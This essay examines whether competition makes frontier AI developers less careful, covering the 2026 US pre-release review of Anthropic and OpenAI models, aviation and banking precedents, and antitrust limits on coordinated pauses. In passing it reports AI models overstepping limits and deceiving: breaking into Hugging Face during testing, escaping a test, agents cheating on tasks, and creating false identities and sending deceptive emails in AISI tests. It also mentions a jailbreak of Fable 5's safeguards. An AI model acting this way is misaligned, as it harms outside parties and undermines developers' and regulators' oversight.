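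Keeley's argument applies to AI developers because they cannot pay for a catastrophe larger than their own value. A profitable developer has more to lose than one that is running out of money, so price competition that pushed a developer towards bankruptcy could make it more reckless. But large future profits encourage caution only if the company is already in a position to earn them. If they go to whichever company is first, as in the race model, larger profits give companies a reason to take more risk.

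### Which conditions fit frontier AI

Competition reduced safety most clearly in the emissions tests, where the customer wanted leniency and other people suffered the harm. It did less damage, or none that researchers could detect, where a failure hurt the customer or the owner and a regulator still oversaw safety. Frontier AI has failures of both kinds, so competition may make developers more careful about those that hurt their customers or themselves and less careful about those that hurt other people.

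| AI failure | Who suffers most | What customers notice | Likely effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent cheats on a customer's task | The customer | Bad work, and low scores in public tests | More care |
| A model helps someone build a weapon | Strangers | Mainly the inconvenience of filters | Less care, as with emissions tests |
| A model breaks into another company during testing | Outsiders, and sometimes the developer's reputation | Little, unless the developer or victim discloses it | Less care, unless liability is strong |
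| A catastrophe costs more than the developer is worth | The public and the developer | Nothing until it happens | Less care, especially from a company with little to lose |

Central approval is mainly meant to prevent the last three failures. For those, the emissions tests and Keeley's account of banks are closer comparisons than airlines are. A developer that makes its agents more reliable to please customers may also prevent some of these failures, because the same bad habits could cause both them and the unreliability. Gray Swan argues that cheating on small tasks points to larger problems when more is at stake. But the market would still not reward a developer for keeping filters that customers dislike, or for spending a month on a test that benefited only outsiders.

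None of the four industries rewarded companies for reaching a new technology first. The studies therefore cover ordinary competition for customers and income, and they cannot show how companies would behave if a small lead in recursive self-improvement might become permanent. That possibility could put much more pressure on AI developers than the garages faced.

The nuclear example suggests the rules can matter more than the number of competitors. Reactor owners benefited from being careful because an unsafe reactor earned nothing while it was shut. An AI developer would have a similar incentive if an unsafe model reliably cost it money, because customers left, courts awarded damages or an authority took the model out of service.

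## What central approval has done in practice

In the summer of 2026 the United States ran something close to an approval system for frontier models, while denying that it was one. The strictest phase lasted only weeks, so the episode is more useful for judging fairness and delay than safety. Aircraft certification, which Amodei wants to imitate, dates from the 1920s and offers better evidence about safety, including what can happen when a company competing closely with a rival does much of the checking itself.

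### The June order

The starting point was the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary arrangement under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The developer and the government would choose those partners together.

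An earlier draft of the order had asked for 90 days, and one before that would have made the review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final version states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or clearance. This is weaker than a ban on licensing because it does not limit the government's existing legal powers, one of which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

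### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. The government had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards. According to Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had approved the release. Another source said only that they had not objected.

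On 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. The next day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. When that failed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone that evening.

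Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported Sacks's allegation that Amodei had dismissed the jailbreak and refused to fix it. An official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, so that the government could first strengthen its own defences. These are serious reasons for wanting a review, but they don't explain why officials acted three days after a release they had known about in advance.

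Anthropic disputed the danger. It tested the technique on older models and found that several could identify the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one flaw, but according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive it had shared Amazon's report with, also thought the government's response was disproportionate. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

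The legal basis was also uncertain. An expert quoted by Freifeld and Shepardson said the Commerce Department had never used this power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Customers use Fable over the internet and never receive a copy, and export rules do not normally cover remote access. S&P Global (2026) reported that the department's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

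On 26 June the government let roughly 100 companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day, after 19 days off the market. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless coding work more often.

### Twenty approved customers

On 25 June, before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to limit the model to a small group of approved partners, the first such request to an American developer, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). About 20 companies received the model the next day. OpenAI proposed names and the government gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). OpenAI said it did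 not want such a process to become the long-term default.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. The model went on general sale on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after its talks with the government, but those changes are not public.

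A White House official denied that any approval had been given. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that the timing of releases was entirely up to the companies (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI also called its own restriction voluntary. But OpenAI had just seen the government force its closest rival's best models off the market, so refusing would have been very risky.

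### Ball's objection

When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, argued that the voluntary programme was really compulsory licensing. In late June, in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he concluded that events had proved him right. His main complaint was that nobody, including the officials deciding, knew what a developer had to do to qualify. He agreed with the officials that the risks were real.

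Ball was too pessimistic in predicting that the government would refuse every general release until it had a safety standard. Both models were on general sale within two weeks, although no standard had appeared. His complaint about missing criteria holds up better, since without a published test another developer could not tell whether OpenAI succeeded through better safeguards, better answers or better relations with the White House.

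He also explained that short delays matter because a developer recovers much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts 150 days, a 13-day restriction takes up 9% of it and a 19-day restriction takes up 13%. A full 30-day review would take up 20%, unless the developer could run it alongside its own final tests.

The government finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. According to Nolan, the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not defined either term. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called it a de facto licensing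 system.

### Who gained, and whether the risk fell

The restrictions hit the two leading developers hardest, which is some evidence against the theory that approval protects incumbents, at least in the short run. Meta and xAI both launched updated models the week GPT-5.6 went on general sale. Approved customers also gained, because they could use tools that their competitors could not buy. Those who had to wait included ordinary customers, companies abroad and security teams that wanted the models for defence.

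The framework could have a different effect from the June restrictions. The three companies that commented on it could adapt to a rule that others had never seen. It also appears to exempt open-weight models, which anyone can download, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. Smaller developers might benefit from avoiding the review, or they might lose customers who preferred a model the government had reviewed.

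There is little evidence that the restrictions reduced any risk. Anthropic's new filter blocked one way around its safeguards, but if the company's tests were right, an attacker could have got the same help from older models that stayed on sale. The government may have used the time to repair its own systems, which would be a benefit, but it has published nothing to show this.

The review also concentrated on what customers might do with a model, but that summer's most alarming failures were misbehaviour by the models themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing. Choosing customers carefully does not prevent misbehaviour that occurs before a model has any. In July, after Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had returned to customers, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in its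 cybersecurity tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Nolan reports that they included creating false identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had switched off important safeguards for the tests, so customers would not necessarily see the same behaviour.

The August framework may address this, because the model is supposed to stay in a secure environment during the 30-day review, with limits on access by the developer's own staff. If the government enforces that, the review would briefly pause internal use as well as release.

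### How an airliner gets its certificate

A manufacturer needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before airlines can fly a new design in the United States. The manufacturer and the agency first agree on which rules apply. If the design has a feature that those rules do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The manufacturer then shows through calculations, laboratory tests and flights that the design meets each requirement. The FAA approves the factory separately, and every finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. The FAA can later order repairs to all aircraft of a type, or ground them.

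The standards are numerical where possible. Under FAA guidance, a failure likely to destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. A "major" failure, which makes the crew's work harder but leaves them in control, may happen about once in 100,000 hours. For a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year, the stricter standard allows one failure in a century and the looser one allows 100 a year, so the engineer's choice of category matters a great deal.

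The FAA has never had enough staff to check everything, so it has long let manufacturers' employees make some findings on its behalf. Boeing ran its own unit for this work from 2009. By the time of the 737 MAX, the unit had about 1,500 people, supervised by an FAA office of about 45. The Department of Transportation's inspector general (2020) found that by late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

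### Approving the 737 MAX

Boeing and Airbus had shared the market for large airliners since Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, with more efficient engines. In July 2011 American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 aircraft from the Airbus A320 family. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but within weeks it committed to putting new engines on the 737 instead.

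The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS could originally move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, but Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees and let the software act on a reading from a single sensor. The inspector general found that Boeing sent the FAA no certification documents describing the change, and that key FAA certification engineers did not know about it.

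Boeing rated an unwanted activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS flight-control software in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds in a 2012 simulator test and judged the result catastrophic. Had Boeing rated the failure "catastrophic", it could not have relied on one sensor.

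Competition also affected what pilots knew. Airlines wanted an aircraft that their existing 737 crews could fly without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training was needed. In 2016 the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a company survey that year, 39% of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA reported some undue pressure.

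The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS. That December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the type the next day, and the United States followed two days after that.

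The House committee blamed production pressure from the contest with Airbus, along with Boeing's concealment of information and its influence over its regulator. The pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because Airbus was in the same contest and had no comparable disaster. But the case shows that an approval rule leaves the incentive to hurry in place and gives a company in a hurry a reason to hide information from the authority or influence its decisions. Having only two large manufacturers in the market did not prevent the disaster either.

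Congress responded in 2020 by tightening the FAA's control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf and requiring manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. The FAA has also used a form of pacing by limiting production. After a panel blew out of a MAX in flight in January 2024, the agency capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 aircraft a month until the company improved its quality control. It raised the cap to 42 in October 2025. Unlike most limits proposed for AI, this one applied to a single company with a known fault, so Airbus could keep expanding.

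### Fifty years of safer flying

Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, despite the MAX crashes. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimated the worldwide risk of dying in an accident or attack at one in 350,000 passenger boardings between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022, when both MAX crashes occurred, the risk was one in 13.7 million, about 39 times lower.

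Certification deserves only part of the credit for aviation's safety. Pilots now train in realistic simulators, cockpit systems warn them about terrain and other aircraft, and independent investigators publish the causes of accidents. Their findings become rules for later designs, which manufacturers can follow because engineers understand fairly well why aircraft fail. AI evaluators have a shorter record to learn from and no accepted equivalent of aviation's limit of one failure in a billion flight hours.

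Aviation also moves more slowly than AI. According to the FAA, certifying a new type of aircraft usually takes five to nine years, and the design may then remain in service for decades, while a frontier model may be out of date in months. An AI authority that worked at the FAA's speed would stop the industry almost completely, so it would have to rely on quicker and weaker evidence.

### Supervisors inside banks

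Amodei's precedent for embedded evaluators is the bank supervisor who works inside the bank. There is good evidence that closer supervision reduces risk. The Federal Reserve gives extra attention to the largest banks in each of its districts, so a bank may get more attention than one of the same size in another district. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared such banks and found that those receiving more attention made less risky loans, yet grew as fast and earned as much as the others.

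On-site examiners can miss serious problems. About 65 federal examiners covered JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in its London office lost around $6.2 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld details of the portfolio from the examiners, but also that the examiners had not followed up on reports of broken risk limits. Supervisors can also notice problems and act too slowly. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in 2023, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

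Embedded evaluators would face both difficulties without a bank examiner's legal powers. If the company that invited them stopped cooperating, they could do little more than report their findings and leave.

### Safety check or barrier to entry

Published criteria would have made the greatest difference in 2026. A developer needs to know whether a rule covers its model before it spends money on training. The government objects that publishing its cyber tests would help attackers, and developers might also train their models to pass them. But the government can publish the threshold and keep the test secret. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that encryption export rules have long done this, by stating the key length that brings a product under control while officials' assessment methods stay classified. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review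 framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from left and right has asked for the AI framework to be published.

Deadlines protect companies that lack the money to wait, but they can weaken the review. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration has worked to target dates for deciding on new drugs. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before the deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though the agency disputed some of the data. For AI, the most important question is what happens when the deadline passes. If models are then approved automatically, an understaffed authority will let dangerous ones through, but if they stay blocked, the deadline gives companies little protection. A reasonable compromise would allow one extension, with written reasons and a fixed end date.

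An appeal need not delay action in an emergency. When the FAA revokes a certificate for urgent safety reasons, the order can take effect at once. The holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there is an emergency. The board must rule on that question within five days, and then has 60 days to decide the whole case. Anthropic had no similar process in June. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. That lack of detail would have made any challenge difficult.

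Equal treatment of existing models matters because exemptions for older products can help some companies and hurt others. The government withdrew Fable 5 over an ability that, by Anthropic's account, older models on sale also had. Boeing, however, benefited from certifying the MAX as an amendment to the 737's 1967 certificate. Parts of the aircraft had to meet only older rules, whereas a new company's design would have had to meet the current ones. Testing existing models too, starting with the most widely used, would avoid both problems.

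The United States still lacks independent funding for evaluators. CAISI, which Trump's administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget and a twentieth of what Anthropic reportedly pays Accenture each year. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), by November the center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and officials had asked it to report informally to a White House office. An agency that depends on one politician's goodwill is no more independent than Boeing's in-house checkers, who depended on the company for their pay. A compulsory levy on developers, at a rate set by law, would give evaluators money that neither a company nor a president could easily withhold.

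An expiry date would make lawmakers decide whether the system had worked. Congress already has to decide every five years whether to renew the fees that drug companies pay for reviews. Five years would be too long for an AI threshold. A threshold of 10^26 operations was once a plausible definition of the frontier, but within about three years it missed most new Claude models. The threshold could expire every year and the authority itself every five. If Congress failed to act, the protection could lapse just as models became more dangerous. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by making the emergency power to withdraw a model permanent and letting only the routine approval requirement expire.

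## When antitrust law treats a safety agreement as a cartel

The United States has no permanent approval authority for AI, so developers that wanted to slow down together would for now have to arrange it themselves. Antitrust law lets competitors share many kinds of safety information. It is much stricter about agreements to delay training or releasing products, and a court might refuse to consider whether such an agreement had prevented a disaster.

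### Two ways to judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court has long read the law as banning only unreasonable restraints. Courts judge most agreements under the *rule of reason*, which weighs harm to competition against benefits to it. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then point to a benefit, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that the companies could have achieved it in a less restrictive way.

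A few kinds of agreement are illegal *per se*, or in themselves. Once a plaintiff proves that competitors fixed a price, for example, the judge will not consider arguments that the price was fair. Agreements to limit output usually get the same treatment because they have the same effect. If the four petrol stations in a town each agree to sell 20% less petrol, the price will rise even though they never agreed on one.

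*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a joint pause in AI development has the form of an output limit. If two developers agree to delay the release of new models from March to September, their customers pay for older models for another six months.

Courts reserve the per se rule for practices that experience has shown to be almost always harmful. They have no such experience with AI pauses, so developers could ask for the rule of reason instead. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a college sports association's limit on televised football games, because a sports league cannot exist without some joint rules, but the association still lost.

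### The engineers' safety defence

Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a benefit. The main precedent is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had about 69,000 members, and its code of ethics forbade them to bid against one another on price. A client had to choose an engineer by reputation before negotiating a fee. If they could not agree, the client could move on to another engineer, but could not compare prices before choosing.

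The Justice Department sued in 1972. The society admitted the ban and defended it on safety grounds. It argued that engineers who had to offer the lowest price would spend less time on each design, which would be "dangerous to the public health, safety, and welfare".

The trial judge ruled against the society without deciding whether low bids led to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court agreed that this question was irrelevant. Under the rule of reason, a court asks whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, not whether competition is good for the public, because Congress settled that question when it passed the Sherman Act. The justices called the society's defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". They added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the law.

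The Court took the same approach in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), when it ruled against a group of dentists who had agreed to withhold patients' X-rays from insurers. The dentists argued that insurers might use the X-rays to refuse necessary treatment.

The engineers' argument closely resembles the argument that competition makes AI more dangerous. In both, a careful professional loses work to a careless one, and the resulting accident may hurt people who were never customers. Developers could not win an antitrust case by repeating those two points alone.

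Developers defending a pause could point to differences from the engineers' case. The engineering society banned price bids for every project, however simple, whereas a pause might apply only to models that had failed a test and end when the developer fixed the fault. States licensed engineers and enforced building codes in 1978, while nobody has comparable authority over AI models. The possible harm from AI is also far greater. Felstead thinks a court might view a monitored pause more favorably for these reasons, particularly because most of the people at risk are not party to any transaction. But a judge could reply that a danger this large is a matter for Congress.

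A more promising defence would argue that a safety standard improves competition, rather than calling competition dangerous. Customers cannot easily judge the safety of a model, so a common standard could help them choose and encourage developers to compete on safety. A court can weigh that benefit to competition. The argument would work well for a standard that stopped agents from deleting customers' files. It would work less well for a pause to prevent a biological attack on people who are not customers, even though such harms give the strongest reason for a joint pause.

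### Four versions of a coordinated pause

The legal risk depends heavily on how developers arrange a pause. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme that begins with tests for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models. They all resume only after meeting certain safety thresholds. The pause would cover training and release, access to similar models already in use, and the publication of related research. The paper describes four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

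**Voluntary pauses.** Under public pressure, each developer decides for itself whether to pause. Felstead sees little risk because a section 1 violation requires an agreement, and a company that acts alone has not made one.

But courts can infer an agreement from public behaviour. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking them to set a minimum ticket price for later showings of their films. The letter named all eight recipients, so each knew that the others had received it. The distributors then did most of what the manager asked, and the Supreme Court held that this was enough to show a conspiracy.

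The FTC can also act against an invitation to collude that nobody accepts. In 2006 it brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, whose chief executive had explained on a public call with investors the terms on which the company would end a price war with its only rival. Valassis settled. A developer therefore takes less legal risk by announcing that it is pausing than by announcing that it will pause if its rivals do. Anthropic's statement in June was closer to the second kind, because the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same.

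Felstead thinks a formal agreement among developers to pause under certain conditions greatly increases the risk of per se treatment. A good agreement would state what triggers the pause, how members check on each other and what happens to a member that cheats. Those terms would make the pause more credible, but they would also give a plaintiff written proof of the agreement.

Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests the models and tells all the developers when to pause. The developers never have to talk to each other. Felstead considers this arrangement more defensible, but one developer's failed test would still hold back another's product.

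Separate contracts don't always protect companies from antitrust liability. Apple signed one with each of five book publishers before it opened its e-book store, and in 2015 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that it had organised a conspiracy among them to raise prices. An auditor could reduce this risk by pausing only the model that had failed its test. But that would leave similar models from other companies in use, which is the problem a coordinated pause is supposed to solve.

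The fourth version is a **legal requirement** that developers test their models and pause when they find a dangerous capability. Obeying a law is not a conspiracy, so this removes most of the antitrust problem. Felstead calls it the cleanest solution, although he thought in June that Congress was unlikely to adopt it soon. In September Amodei asked for coordination, the second version, which carries the most legal risk. In November he proposed legislation, which carries the least.

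Companies need a law, not just encouragement from officials, to gain immunity from antitrust claims. In the 1930s, large oil companies bought surplus gasoline to support its price and later argued that government officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940) that informal approval gave them no immunity. President Trump's signature on the White House accord therefore would not protect developers if they used their regular meetings on standards to agree on a slower pace of development.

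A company's lawyers might advise against a joint pause even if they expected to win in court. Felstead points to years of litigation, class actions, and state attorneys general, who can sue regardless of what the federal government decides. Successful plaintiffs also receive three times their losses. If a six-month delay made a subscription worth $1 a month less to each of 20 million people, their losses would total $120 million, and a successful suit would cost the companies $360 million.

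### Asking the government for the same restraint

Competitors may generally ask the government to impose a restraint that they could not lawfully agree to among themselves. Lawyers call this the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases.

In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railways had hired a publicity firm to campaign for laws that would hurt long-distance trucking. The firm often disguised the railways' part in the campaign. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Sherman Act did not apply, even if the railways' only aim was to destroy their competitors. It reasoned that people have a right to petition the government, and that officials need to hear from the people a law would affect.

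*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended this protection to lobbying of the executive branch, and its facts are closer to the dispute over AI. Small coal companies accused the miners' union and large coal companies of persuading the secretary of labor to set a high minimum wage for firms selling coal to a federal power agency. The smaller firms struggled to pay it. The Court held that joint efforts to influence officials do not break antitrust law, even when the aim is to eliminate competition.

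Antitrust law would allow Anthropic and OpenAI to jointly ask Congress for a compulsory 90-day wait before developers use a new model to build its successor, even if the two companies hoped the wait would ruin a smaller rival. Critics who accuse the developers of seeking regulation to protect themselves may be right, but that motive does not make lobbying illegal. The companies could be liable, however, if they privately promised each other to wait 90 days, even if they sincerely wanted to prevent a catastrophe.

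The protection does not cover competitors who restrain trade among themselves to put pressure on the government. In 1983, lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., refused new cases until the city raised their pay, and the Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) that the boycott was illegal per se. Developers that stopped work together until Congress passed a safety law might face the same objection.

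The protection may also not cover a private body that writes safety standards. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the piping around electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a private fire-safety association's model code. They recruited 230 new members to vote against it and won by 394 votes to 390. Many state and local governments routinely adopted the code, but the Court held that this did not make the vote a petition to the government. Developers writing a common AI standard could also lose the protection if they used the standard to exclude a rival's product.

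### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay, four people who pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (which the reports call SpaceXAI) in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

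The plaintiffs object to private agreement among the companies, relying on the same principle as the engineers case. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The plaintiffs do not deny that AI may need to slow down, and they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

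Most of their evidence comes from 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei within hours. Amodei's essay resembles the letter in *Interstate Circuit* because it addressed a common plan to the whole industry. But agreeing with an essay is different from agreeing to act on it. Musk's entire reply was "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither he nor Altman had fully endorsed the plan. Altman did promise to admit embedded evaluators, but that promise allows inspection without limiting what OpenAI may build.

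The plaintiffs trace the alleged agreement to the "Pacing the Frontier" statement in July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. That evidence seems even weaker, because individual employees signed the statement and they were asking the government for help, which *Noerr* generally protects.

Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement before their case can proceed. Similar behaviour is not enough if each company might have chosen it independently, and OpenAI had an obvious reason of its own to pause training after its models escaped a test. The plaintiffs would also have to show that they suffered a loss, which may be hard because OpenAI and Google released five new models within nine days in November. The public evidence looks too thin to prove an agreement to slow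 down.

Records of private talks might change that. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, has said the company worked with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs could demand documents about those talks. As of late September, the court had not ruled on whether the case could proceed or whether the four plaintiffs could represent other subscribers.

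### Whether developers need a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work, and Lehane saw no need for one if the three companies only talked about safety. They may have had different activities in mind, and so disagree less than it seems. Companies can already hold most safety conversations lawfully. But Amodei's second step includes limits on the rate of AI progress, and he acknowledged that some useful coordination would be "legally challenging". A waiver that covered only conversations would not make an agreement on pace lawful.

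Existing law protects some cooperation. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of a project owe only actual damages, rather than triple, if they lose a lawsuit. The act could cover joint safety testing, but it does not protect general limits on what the companies may research separately.

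Uncertainty may still discourage lawful work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 but used only models they had already released. In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead suggested that they may have feared attracting regulators' attention. The companies might also have been protecting trade secrets.

The main proposal for an exemption is older than Amodei's essay. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on 23 July. They presented it mainly as a defence against Chinese companies that copy American models through distillation. It would protect two kinds of cooperation:

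- exchanging information or help to deal with a listed security risk
- agreeing to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI in order to reduce such a risk.

The listed risks include theft by a foreign adversary, help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and autonomous self-improvement that could lead to any of these. The second kind of cooperation is very close to a coordinated pause. Before starting one, companies would have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction.

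| What competitors do | American law now | Under the Schiff–Banks bill |
|---|---|---|
| Share details of an attack on their models | Usually lawful | Protected |
| Test each other's models for dangerous abilities | Rule of reason | Protected if it concerns a listed risk |
| Write a common safety standard | Usually rule of reason; risky if it excludes a rival | Partly protected, depending on its purpose |
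| Delay models that share a dangerous ability | Possibly illegal per se | Protected after written notice |
| Limit the general pace of AI progress | Probably illegal per se | Protected only if they can tie the limit to a specific listed risk |
| Fix subscription prices | Illegal per se | Still illegal |

If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did served another purpose. If two developers delayed a model that could help make a biological weapon, but internal emails showed that they also wanted to save money on computing, they might lose the protection even though the danger was real. Because the protection would be only a defence, companies might have to go through an expensive lawsuit even if they met this strict test.

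The bill does less to prevent a bad agreement from taking effect. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department, but they could start as soon as they had sent the notice, without its permission. No independent evaluator would have to confirm the risk, and the pause would have no maximum length. The notice would stay secret, so customers and smaller rivals might never learn that a pause existed. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk, for instance by letting a careless developer take the lead. But the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers are not experts in assessing that risk.

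*The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a summary by Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts among the practices that would stay illegal. In the bill itself, the sentence prohibiting them covers only information sharing. An agreement to delay a model would have to pass the exclusive-purpose test, which should exclude price-fixing but might leave more room for argument about a boycott. Extending the prohibition to agreements of this kind would be an easy improvement.

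Google and the Future of Life Institute endorsed the bill, and both sponsors of the Frontier Act support it in the House. Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The separate Schiff–Banks bill has made little progress. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists no Senate action on it after its introduction.

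The idea met more resistance after Amodei asked for a waiver. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in a personal capacity that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Senator Hawley told a hearing on 30 September, "No to the antitrust exemption". He also rejected letting the companies write the rules, and proposed making them liable for harm from recklessly designed agents. His position is consistent with his earlier support for licensing and compulsory testing, because developers don't need an exemption to obey rules written by the government.

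### New guidance from the agencies

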